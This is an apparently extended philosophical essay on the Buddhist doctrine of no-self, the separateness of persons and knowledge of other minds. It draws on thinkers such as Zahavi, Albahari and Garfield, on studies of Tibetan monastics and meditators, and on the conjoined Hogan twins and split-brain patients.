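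Johnston also denies that the transplant has consequences for ordinary life. According to Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, Johnston thinks identity is indeterminate when people divide, and that such cases imply nothing about what is valuable in the actual world. One could add that Anna might reasonably care about both survivors of a freak operation and still care about her own future in the usual way. Garrett disputes that identity is indeterminate in these cases, and thinks that if division has no such consequences, Johnston has not given the right reason.

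If Johnston is right, Anna can put her own toothache first without believing in a deep self, provided her concern survives criticism. Śāntideva criticised such concern at length, and Johnston later moved some way towards his view. According to *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, Johnston denies in *Surviving Death* (2010) that selves exist and argues that extremely good people literally survive their own deaths in "the onward rush of Mankind". On this view, how separate a person is from others depends partly on how good she is.

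### Whether usefulness justifies the line

Hidalgo thinks that a more radical reductionism, which Siderits reconstructs from Vasubandhu's tradition, can escape Johnston's objection. On this account, a conventional truth may use convenient fictions, such as persons, as long as it reliably leads to successful practice. Thinking in terms of persons makes people prudent, as Siderits argued in defence of Śāntideva. It also discourages crime, since a thief may hold back if he expects to be punished himself. The Buddhist can then accept that only the basic facts matter without concluding that nothing matters, because painfulness is itself a basic fact. This answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that pains consist in the motions of particles.

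If persons are a convention, people could have adopted a different one. Hidalgo compares explaining disease by an imbalance of the body's humours with explaining it by germs, and says we should prefer germs because thinking in terms of them cures more people. We can compare conventions about persons in the same way. If everyone treated each day's Anna as a new person, few people would save money or go to the dentist. If everyone treated Anna and Ben as one person, nobody could rely on the convention, because a drill in Ben's tooth does not hurt Anna and she cannot move his arm by deciding to. Treating a single stream as one person works better than either because of how events are actually connected. Siderits accepts something like this, since he holds that some ultimate truth explains why a conventional truth succeeds.

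This justifies having the line, but not every use people make of it. A hospital assigns each nurse to a ward because patients do better that way. But if a patient from another ward collapses in the corridor, a nurse who is free to help can't use her assignment as an excuse to refuse. On Siderits's view, Anna likewise has no excuse for not helping Ben when she could do so just as easily.

Hidalgo goes further. He thinks that since persons are fictions, and rights, promises and special duties to friends presuppose persons, only impersonal reasons to reduce suffering remain. But this assumes that reasons must rest on what is ultimately real, which Johnston denies. Anna's present thoughts also have closer causal links to her own future pains than to Ben's, and these links do not depend on the fiction of persons. Hidalgo mentions scholars who think that conventional things exist, though in a lesser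 way than ultimate ones. If they are right, persons may be real enough to have friends and keep promises.

### A self in every experience

Parfit and Siderits treat the subject of an experience as something that analysis can remove. Dan Zahavi, a Danish philosopher in the *phenomenological* tradition, which studies experience as people live through it, thinks that the subject is there in the experience itself. Evan Thompson, who defends a similar view, explains it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Losing Ourselves*, a critical review of a book by Jay Garfield. The argument, transferred to the dinner table, goes as follows:

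1. Ben's toothache feels like something.
2. It does not occur anonymously, as Lichtenberg's "it thinks" suggests. It feels like something *for Ben*, who lives through it.
3. He does not need to reflect to be aware of it in this way. When he looks at an apple, the apple is the object of his attention, but he also experiences his seeing, without making it a second object.
4. Anna can be aware of the same ache, but she meets it in another person, through his wince and his words.
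5. The difference between self and other is therefore already present in how experiences are given, before anyone has a theory about selves.

Zahavi calls the feature in the second step *for-me-ness*, and philosophers call this thinnest kind of self the *minimal self*. Thompson says that the word describes how people have experiences, as an adverb would, so Ben has his experiences "minely". The minimal self is not a separate thing that has the ache. Barma (2014), in *The Self Illusion*, quotes Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher's claim that nothing without this dimension "deserves to be called a self". They add that I can worry about how my experiences make up a life story only if those experiences are already given as mine.

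The objection is serious for Buddhists because it does not rely on anything permanent, independent or in control, so Vasubandhu's arguments against a lasting self do not answer it. It also changes how we should think about knowing others. Zahavi follows Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who held that if I had the same access to another person's experience as to my own, that experience would be part of me. On this view, Anna's inability to feel Ben's ache as he does is not a gap in her knowledge of him, because it is part of what makes him somebody else. Ayer had made a similar point about telepathy. But a sceptic who doubts that Ben feels anything will also doubt that there is an ache for Anna to perceive in his face.

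For-me-ness is less help in explaining why there are two minds. If Anna and Ben both have toothaches, each ache is "for me" to the one who has it, just as every place is "here" to someone standing in it. Since both aches have this feature, it can't distinguish them. Thompson insists that Zahavi never meant it to. He reads Zahavi as contrasting the way my experiences are given to me with the way yours are given to me, not as describing a mark that mine have and yours lack. This is a good defence, but it means that Zahavi presupposes two streams and describes how each appears from within.

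Thompson partly explains what holds a single stream of consciousness together. The stream retains its own earlier phases, so someone listening to a melody hears each note as following the ones before. This connects Ben's experiences over a few seconds without requiring an owner, but we still need a brain or a series of causes to connect the Ben who falls asleep with the one who wakes up.

Zahavi's description explains why Anna has to ask Ben about his pain but never has to ask about her own. A perfectly unselfish person would be in the same position, so the description gives Anna no reason to put herself first.

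### Awareness without an owner

The Buddhist doctrine of reflexive awareness, on which Dharmakīrti relied, closely resembles Zahavi's view. Dharmakīrti's predecessor Dignāga defended it with an argument about memory. When Anna remembers yesterday's blue sky, she also remembers seeing it, so she must have experienced her seeing at the time. Thompson uses the same argument. Buddhist replies to Zahavi accept most of what he describes but deny that it amounts to a self.

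Georges Dreyfus, who trained as a Tibetan Buddhist monk, grants that consciousness is always subjective. But he reserves the word "self" for something enduring and bounded, and he finds only a changing series of self-aware events. Joel Krueger denies that we can infer *who* has an experience from *how* it is given. Matthew MacKenzie also argues that awareness can be reflexive without a self. In later work he describes the sense of self as something a living creature keeps producing by taking some of its experiences as its own.

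This dispute is partly about the word "self", since Zahavi does not claim that the minimal self is a lasting thing. In *The Sāṁmitīyas and the Case of the Missing Who*, Carpenter identifies a disagreement that goes beyond the word. She says that no Buddhist has trouble with the fact that there is something it is like to have an experience. Buddhists object to "mineness", the division of the world into what is mine, and so of special concern to me, and everything else. They want to get rid of that division because they think it causes suffering.

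If Ben lost every trace of this feeling of mineness, it seems his ache would still be given only to him, since the monk Sāriputta had lost that feeling and still reported only his own meditations. So no-self does not seem to remove the bare difference in access, though it might remove the habit of claiming experiences. Researchers have since tried to find out from experienced meditators whether that habit can disappear. Zahavi has a strong case about the difference in access but has shown much less about the habit.

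Replacing the minimal self with reflexive awareness makes little progress beyond Dharmakīrti on the other two questions. Each of Ben's mental events is present to itself and not to Anna, which was the starting point of Dharmakīrti's proof of other minds. But an event aware only of itself is not present to Ben's next thought either, so Dreyfus and Krueger need causes to join Ben's thoughts into one series. An event's awareness of itself also does not imply that Anna has a duty to help Ben or that she may favour herself.

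Miri Albahari gives a bolder answer in *Analytical Buddhism* (2006), which distinguishes two kinds of ownership. Ben's ache belongs to him *perspectivally* because it appears from his point of view and nobody else's. It belongs to him *personally* when he identifies with it and feels it as his. In Barma's summary, people create a bounded, personal self by identifying with mental and bodily events that are in themselves impersonal. Albahari thinks this bounded self is an illusion, but that the awareness to which everything appears is not. She describes this awareness as a unified witness that belongs to nobody.

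This witness makes the separateness of minds more puzzling. It has no thoughts, feelings or character of its own, so nothing distinguishes Ben's witness from Anna's. Cartesian substances raised the same problem, and Yājñavalkya avoided it by saying that there is only one inner seer. Albahari has since argued that a single consciousness, with no particular point of view, is the ground of everything, which seems the natural conclusion if the witness is real. She would then have to explain, as Yājñavalkya did, why the consciousness that Anna and Ben share does not give her his toothache. Her moral lesson does not depend on whether there is one witness or two, because in either case Anna would lose one motive for selfishness if she stopped identifying with her own pains.

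Monima Chadha, by contrast, does without the witness too. She interprets Vasubandhu as holding that experiences have no subject or owner, so the impression of owning them needs explaining and is not evidence of an owner. Vasubandhu himself explained it by the inborn habit of "I"-thoughts. Chadha also disagrees with Siderits about persons, arguing that Buddhists should give up persons as well as selves, and that this means reconsidering practices such as praise, blame and compensation.

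If ownership is only an impression, it can't separate Ben's pain from Anna's. Chadha must therefore distinguish them by their causes, as Vasubandhu did, and accept whatever vagueness that brings. Her view also gives Anna the least reason to favour herself, since it doesn't keep the self even as a useful fiction. But it is hard to live by, because Ben needs to know who owes him an apology for breaking his tooth, and a society that stopped asking who was responsible might not suffer less.

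Jonardon Ganeri, who found Vasubandhu's account of ownership unconvincing, offers an alternative to both the Buddhist stream and the Cartesian substance. In *The Self* (2012) he draws on several Indian schools, including materialists who held that the mind emerges from the body, and argues that selves are real and embodied. On his account, a state of mind is Ben's because he lives through it, he can endorse or disown it, and processes he never notices coordinate it with his other states. In *Attention, Not Self* (2017) Ganeri turns to Buddhaghosa and argues that attention explains much of what philosophers have used a self to explain.

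Ganeri's earlier account answers the bundling problem more fully than any other in this debate, because a living body does the coordinating and Anna and Ben have separate bodies. It also explains, as causes alone do not, why Anna can make Ben want to see a dentist but can't make his decision for him or answer for it. That gives her a reason to respect his choices, and perhaps to ask him before she phones the dentist. But the account involves separate selves, so a Buddhist who accepted it would give up a good part of the no-self doctrine.

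### Persons who need one another

Jay Garfield, an American philosopher who works on Buddhism, argues in *Losing Ourselves* (2022) that there are persons but no selves. He draws on Hume and on Candrakīrti, a seventh-century Indian philosopher of the Madhyamaka school. Candrakīrti tells of a man who fears that there is a poisonous snake in his wall, searches the house for an elephant, and relaxes when he finds none. Garfield thinks people make the same mistake when they refute a crude idea, such as that the self is the body, and leave their real belief in a self untouched.

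He tries to bring that belief into the open by asking readers to imagine having somebody else's body, and then somebody else's mind, while remaining themselves. Anyone who can follow this, he says, must already take themselves to be something that has a mind and a body and could exchange both. Thompson replies that being able to follow the exercise doesn't show that someone already held this belief, because the exercise may itself produce the idea of a self that could exchange one mind for another.

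Garfield's positive claim is that shared practices make people persons, much as they turn pieces of paper into money. *Second Persons and the Constitution of the First Person* (Garfield 2019) supports this claim with the work of the developmental psychologist Vasudevi Reddy. Infants of two to four months respond with pleasure or fear when someone looks at them, and try to attract the person's attention. By six to eight months they follow other people's gaze. Infants also get ready to be lifted when a parent reaches down, and play a different part from the parent in peekaboo. Reddy concludes that babies become aware of themselves and of the person who says "you" together, rather than first discovering their own minds and then guessing that others have them. This happens long before they can pass the standard tests of understanding false beliefs, at about four.

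If this is right, Descartes and Mill were wrong to put self-knowledge before knowledge of others. Garfield thinks that knowing oneself is continuous with knowing others, because Anna learned to interpret her own feelings and other people's in the same exchanges. This gives some evidence for what Strawson argued from the concept of a person. It does not defeat the sceptic, since a baby would presumably also respond to a sufficiently lifelike machine, but it makes solipsism look like a late and artificial doubt rather than everyone's starting point.

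Garfield goes further and concludes that these exchanges constitute people as subjects: "Ontogenesis here constitutes ontology." The evidence does not support a claim that strong. A newborn with colic is in pain before it has taken part in any such exchange, and its pain is already separate from its mother's. Relations with others may make a baby into a person who can say "I" and keep a promise, but two streams have to exist before one person can address another. Garfield's own sources support this view. One of them, the Indian philosopher K. C. Bhattacharyya, argued in 1930 that nobody else is aware of my subjectivity in the way that it is present to me. Thompson thinks that even persons are not wholly conventional. An organism maintains itself as an individual whatever anyone says about it, unlike a chariot, which is one thing because people treat it as one.

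Garfield is more original about concern for others. Buddhaghosa's monk begins with his own wish to be happy, and Śāntideva wants people to extend the notion of self to other beings. Garfield thinks that self-regard can't be extended, because others are not oneself. Children already respond with care to the people they deal with face to face, and moral education extends that response to people they have never met. On this account, Anna helps Ben because he is sitting across the table and has told her that his tooth hurts. She needs no argument that his pain is ownerless or really hers. But her response comes easily only because Ben is in front of her, so she needs moral education to extend it to strangers.

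Garfield also holds, in line with a long tradition, that belief in a self undermines ethics by encouraging egoism. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, observes that many moral traditions, Eastern and Western, treat self-regard as the root problem of human life rather than one failing among others. Thompson calls the step from believing in a self to egoism "a huge non sequitur", and he is right that the belief does not entail egoism. Christians have believed in individual souls and taught that people should love their neighbours as themselves. A weaker claim, that the feeling of being a separate self makes people more selfish on the whole, could still be true, but it needs evidence about how people behave. Garfield's own account of infancy is also a reason not to make too much depend on the belief. If Anna could respond to another person's face before she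 had any opinion about selves, she need not give up her belief in a self to care about Ben.

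## Evidence from monastics, meditators and joined brains, 2016 to 2026

Parfit said that giving up the belief in a lasting self made him care more about other people, and Garfield thinks the belief encourages egoism. Psychologists can test such claims by comparing people who hold the belief with people who deny it. Nichols, Strohminger, Garfield and a colleague made this comparison in *Death and the Self* (2018).

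### Monastics and the fear of death

The team gave the same questionnaires to Tibetan monastics from two places in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus around Varanasi, and Americans online. Participants rated how connected they were to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years. They also rated how strongly they agreed that a core of the self stays the same throughout life, and how much the destruction of the self frightened them when they thought of dying within a year.

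Some of them were then asked to imagine that they had an illness that would kill them in six months, and that a single dose of medicine would give them six months more. They could take it or let it go to a stranger much like them with the same illness, whom they would never meet. The dose might give the stranger anything from one extra month to more than five years.

| Group | Connection with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self at death (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
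|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tibetan monastics** | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| **Lay Tibetans** | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | no data |
| **Bhutanese Buddhists** | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | no data |
| **Hindus** | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| **Americans** | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |

The first two columns come from 520 people, the third from 1,585 and the last from 1,181. The monastics denied the self more firmly than any other group. All of them gave a zero for their connection with themselves in five years, and 95 per cent said that they cope with the thought of death by reflecting that no self stays the same. Yet they feared losing the self far more than any other group. The team also asked thirty Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, and they averaged 2.23 on the same scale.

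The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups, so doubt about rebirth does not explain their fear. They were also not more afraid of death in general. When the team included other worries, such as what would happen to their families, the monastics' scores were like those of most other groups.

The researchers had predicted the opposite on both fear and generosity. The results would have surprised Śāntideva too. He argued that a person's future self is already somebody else, and on that view a monk who keeps the medicine is choosing six months for one other person over five years for another. The monastics also cared a great deal about the next six months of their own lives, so they had not sunk into the apathy that Harris feared.

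Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics deny the self sincerely but still feel like the same person over time, because they remember their past and look forward to their future as everyone does. They cite the autobiography of Milarepa, a Tibetan saint, who describes his overwhelming grief at finding his mother's bones as something that happened to him. The doctrine may have weakened only the monastics' sense of continuing from one life to the next. Death would then threaten the one kind of self they still believed in, while Christians and Hindus expect theirs to survive.

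This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it. It also fits a traditional Buddhist distinction between a belief in the self learned from doctrine, which argument can remove, and an inborn one, which only long meditation can remove. The study is good evidence that accepting no-self as a teaching does not make people less attached to themselves. None of the participants was a long-term meditator, so the study does not show what years of practice might do.

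The medicine choice was imaginary, and a monk might keep the medicine because he thinks he can do more good in six months than a random stranger could in five years. Lay Buddhists didn't answer this question, so the results can't show whether Buddhist belief or monastic life accounts for the monks' answers.

The philosophical article *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* takes the result as evidence against the consolation Parfit found in his view. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but a few researchers have since studied meditators. One group shows people their own face or a stranger's alongside a word that is either about death or merely unpleasant. The brain normally responds distinctively to an unexpected picture after about a quarter of a second. According to *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, that response disappeared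 when people saw their own face with a word about death, as if the brain treated death as something that happens to others. People who had long used ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, still showed this pattern. But *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* reports signs that experienced insight meditators accept death at this level of perception.

That result supports the idea that practice calms people about death in a way doctrine cannot, though meditators who volunteer for such studies may have been calmer to begin with. Calm can also come from believing that consciousness survives death. In *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life*, Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 long-term meditators, and the most common view, held by 40 per cent, was that consciousness survives the body. Many based this on having experienced awareness in meditation as something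 that endures. Such an awareness is closer to Albahari's witness, or even to Yājñavalkya's inner seer, than to a stream in which nothing lasts.

### Suspending the sense of a boundary

In *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, Dor-Ziderman, Ataria and colleagues (2016) studied what happens in the brain when people's *sense of boundaries* fades, their term for the experience of being an "I" separate from the world. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Their main recordings came from one very experienced meditator, and they checked the results against recordings of ten others.

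A later, larger study by Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues, *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*, recorded brain activity in 46 meditators whose lifetime practice ranged from 115 to nearly 25,000 hours. All of them first took a three-week course on the sense of boundaries. During the recording, they spent a minute at a time either dissolving the boundary or deliberately keeping it, for example by attending to where the body ends. They also had rest periods when their minds could wander. Interviewers then asked them in detail what each state had been like.

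When the boundary faded, a fast brain rhythm, strongest at about 27 cycles a second, weakened, especially in a region towards the back of the brain near the midline. The change in that region came mostly from a subgroup who described radical experiences, such as no longer being located anywhere or no longer being the one who acts. The change was larger in people who had meditated more. It matched what people said in the interviews but not their answers to standard questionnaires, which suggests that questionnaires alone may not be enough to study the self.

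In the newest work, *Decoding the Self* (2025), Röhr, Atad and colleagues trained a computer program on the same recordings, from 41 of the meditators, to tell which state a person was in from a few seconds of brain activity. Its best accuracy was about 64 per cent when it had learned from the same person's brain activity, and about 57 per cent when it had learned only from other people's. Guessing would be right half the time.

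There is a small detectable difference, but it is uncertain what the difference reflects. The program was best at distinguishing dissolution from rest, and meditating differs from daydreaming in many ways besides the sense of boundaries. The larger studies share one set of recordings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each team had recruited its own volunteers. The volunteers had also just taken a course on what they were supposed to experience.

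In interviews for *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation*, some meditators described losing the sense of location, agency and bodily form, and even the first-person perspective. These accounts do not settle the dispute over the minimal self, because defenders of reflexive awareness can also explain how someone could remember such a state.

Losing the sense of a boundary is only one of several changes that meditators report. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, interviewed Buddhist meditators about difficulties that had arisen in their practice and distinguished six changes in the sense of self, including loss of the sense of ownership or agency and a change in the boundary between self and other. Finnigan (2025), in *Self-related processing removal or revision?*, reviews Britton and Lindahl's evidence that people whose sense of self fades further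 tend to have more trouble functioning. She accepts the evidence but denies that it counts against no-self, because the teaching, as Ṭhānissaro and Siderits read it, does not require people to get rid of every sense of self. They can keep using ideas of themselves and replace harsh ones with kinder ones.

### Feeling boundless and knowing another mind

*Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, a 2026 study of psychedelics rather than meditation, infers that the brain actively maintains the boundary between self and world. This is plausible for the felt boundary, but that feeling can disappear while the actual boundary remains, as when a numb arm seems to have no edges. These meditators' experiences therefore do not show that the separation between minds is unreal.

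In body-scan meditation, a person moves her attention slowly through her body, and some practitioners find that the body's outline dissolves, an experience Buddhists call *bhaṅga*. *Learning to attenuate myself*, also from 2026, suggests that the brain learns to predict the body's signals so well that it turns them down, which makes the outline fade. If this is right, Anna loses her sense of where she ends because she gets less information about her own body, and she gets no more information about Ben's.

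A simple experiment would separate the two questions. While Anna is in a state of dissolution, someone in another room could prick Ben's finger at random moments, and Anna could try to say when. The recording sessions did not include such a test, and no theory of the brain rhythms involved suggests that she would succeed. Only the old stories of monks trained to read minds suggest it, and even those monks were not supposed to lose the sense that the other person was separate.

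The researchers learned about the meditators' minds in the ordinary way, by asking them. Even the computer program depended on the meditators following instructions, because those instructions supplied the labels it learned from. Its modest success with new people slightly supports Hyslop's principle that like causes have like effects, because it shows that similar experiences go with somewhat similar brain activity in different people. It does not answer a sceptic, who could say that well-made machines would show the same pattern.

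### Two girls and a bridge

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in October 2006, may have access to each other's experiences without asking. They are joined at the head, and scans show what looks like a thin band of tissue linking one girl's thalamus to the other's. Most signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, so a signal from one girl's eye or skin might reach the other girl's brain through nerve tissue. Grierson reports in *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* that Krista flinched when Tatiana had an injection eight hours after they were born.

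The evidence is suggestive but uneven. When Krista and Tatiana were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. The area of Krista's brain that handles vision responded strongly, and the test also worked the other way round. Dominus (2011) reports in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* that the neurosurgeon did not publish these results and that some neuroscientists think the method cannot show exactly which region responded, though they would mostly agree that any response points to a connection.

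Dominus, a journalist, spent five days with the family when the girls were four. She tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista could not see it, and Krista said, "Now do me." She heard one girl name a toy that only the other could see, and watched one point to the spot where somebody was touching her sister. Sometimes they failed. In a clinic, their neurologist handed Tatiana a stuffed turkey out of Krista's sight and asked Krista what it was. Krista said, "Robin?", which the neurologist thought was remarkably close. David Carmel, a neuroscientist whom Dominus consulted, pointed out that girls joined at the head can feel each other's smallest movements, so one girl might use them to guess what the other is looking at.

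Other claims rest on the family's word or on television documentaries. Their mother says she has never seen one girl happy without the other, and the girls have said they talk to each other in their heads. Such reports are easy to garble. In Dominus's version of the best-known story, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana tries to scrape it off her own tongue, but Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, reverses the girls' roles. Mind Hacks' *Best of both worlds* (2010) cautions that parents often credit their children with special abilities that vanish under formal testing. When Cochrane wrote, no journal had published a thorough first-hand study of the twins. He suggests an easy test of the silent conversations, in which the girls agree on a number between one and a thousand without speaking and then say it aloud at the same moment.

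### One pain or two

If the observations are broadly right, Tatiana feels a pain when something hurts Krista's arm. The philosopher Cochrane considers two explanations. On the *sharing* view, both girls have one and the same pain, although they remain two people with different experiences overall. On the *divergence* view, each girl has her own pain, either because the signal splits before anyone feels anything or because one girl's pain produces a copy in the other.

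No report from the girls could settle the matter, because a perfect copy would feel the same as a shared pain. In principle, one could try to change the feel of one girl's pain without changing the other's, but nobody has the means to do that safely. Cochrane therefore turns to a general argument about the brain:

1. There is no single place in the brain where everything becomes conscious. Different regions handle different features of an experience.
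2. So each feature of a conscious experience is located where the brain processes that feature. Copying it somewhere else would be wasteful, and neuroscientists have found little sign that brains do so.
3. The brain processes important features of pain in the thalamus and before the signal reaches it.
4. When a signal from Krista's arm reaches Tatiana, it has already been through those stages in Krista's brain.
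5. So when both girls are conscious of the pain, they are conscious of some of the same features, in the same place. To that extent they share it.

The second step is more doubtful. Some theorists hold that a signal becomes conscious only when it interacts with much of the rest of the brain, and the rest of Krista's brain is distinct from the rest of Tatiana's. Cochrane replies that this confuses what makes a feature conscious with the feature itself, which stays where it is. But if the features in Krista's thalamus are not yet an experience, the girls may share only the raw material of two experiences, much as Anna and Ben see by the light of one lamp without sharing an act of seeing. Cochrane makes his conclusion conditional on proper tests of what the twins can do. It is best treated as a reasonable possibility, which he has shown that nothing in the idea of a person rules out.

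He also offers an explanation for cases in which the girls differ. When they fell while sledging and Tatiana landed on her buttock, Krista said afterwards that she felt it but it didn't hurt. Researchers distinguish the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, so the girls might share the sensation without the unpleasantness.

### One brain cut in two

The split-brain patient Parfit described is the opposite case, a single brain without the usual link between its hemispheres. Outside experiments, these patients mostly carry on as before. Todd Feinberg, a neurologist who spoke to Dominus, has described patients who still feel like one whole person even though one hand throws a spoon or tears up money against their wishes. He told her that the Hogan twins struck him as the mirror image of this, since they are linked and yet each acts as a whole.

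Philosophers disagree about how many streams of consciousness a split-brain patient has. Some say two, because one half of the brain can fail to recognise an object that the other half knows. Tim Bayne and others say one, because deeper parts of the brain still connect the halves. A few have explored a third answer, that the patient's consciousness is *partially unified*. An emotion might be joined with what each half sees, although the two sights are not joined with each other. This answer fits the anatomy, since the brain is also only partly divided.

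Critics of partial unity usually object that nobody can imagine what it would be like. Elizabeth Schechter replies that nobody can imagine having two separate streams either, and that we should not expect to be able to, because both views give up the idea of a single point of view. A better objection is that the emotion may occur twice, once in each half of the brain. The same doubt arises about the twins, and in both cases the evidence fits either answer. Schechter made the case for partial unity in 2014 but did not ultimately defend it in her 2018 book.

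### Streams that overlap

For a Cartesian, an experience is a state of the substance that has it, so each experience must belong to exactly one mind. She can still account for the Hogan twins by saying that two minds are united with two joined bodies. Each girl would then have her own pain from a common cause, as on the divergence view. Split-brain patients are harder for her to explain, because she has to say whether the operation leaves one soul or two. She cannot tell from their behaviour, which looks undivided in some ways and divided in others.

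If a stream is only a series of causes and effects, there is less to explain. Siderits proposed grouping mental events where the connections among them are densest. The connections inside each twin's brain are presumably far denser than those across the thin bridge, so there are two streams, as everyone who knows the girls assumes. Krista once announced, "I am just me," and Tatiana at once said the same. But Siderits's account doesn't require streams to have sharp edges. One pain could have effects in both streams and belong to both, as a stretch of road can belong to two routes.

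A Buddhist who accepts this has to revise some older ideas. Vasubandhu denied that two people's minds are related as cause and effect, but the twins' minds seem to be, even without speech. Defining a stream by tracing each event back to its immediate predecessor would also be a problem, since a shared pain could lead back to two different pasts. These problems are real but concern details, because the Buddhist view still allows a pain to occur in two minds, though rarely, while the Cartesian view rules it out.

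This gives the causal account a limited advantage. It can accept either sharing or divergence, while the Cartesian view can accept only divergence, so good evidence of sharing would count heavily against the Cartesian view. Nobody has such evidence yet. But the split-brain cases suggest that a mind can be more or less unified, which is easier to understand if minds are made of connections than if they have no parts.

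Overlap would help less than one might expect with knowing other minds. If Krista and Tatiana share a pain, Krista knows what that pain is like for Tatiana by having it. But she can't tell from the inside whether they share one pain or each has her own copy, and a sceptic could insist that Krista's is a copy, or that Tatiana feels nothing. In a documentary, Krista says "my sister has a headache" just before both of them howl, but she still has to work out which of them the headache started in.

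A connection of this kind also does not stop people from putting themselves first. One evening in a hotel restaurant, Krista bit into a chicken finger and Tatiana, who was not eating it, began to cry that it was "yucky". Krista, who liked it, tried to push it into Tatiana's mouth and then pulled her hair. Dominus noticed that when the girls fought, they scratched and slapped each other while reaching for their own cheeks to soothe the pain. If one girl's slap really hurts them both, each has a selfish reason not to hit her sister, but at the age of four that reason did not always stop them.
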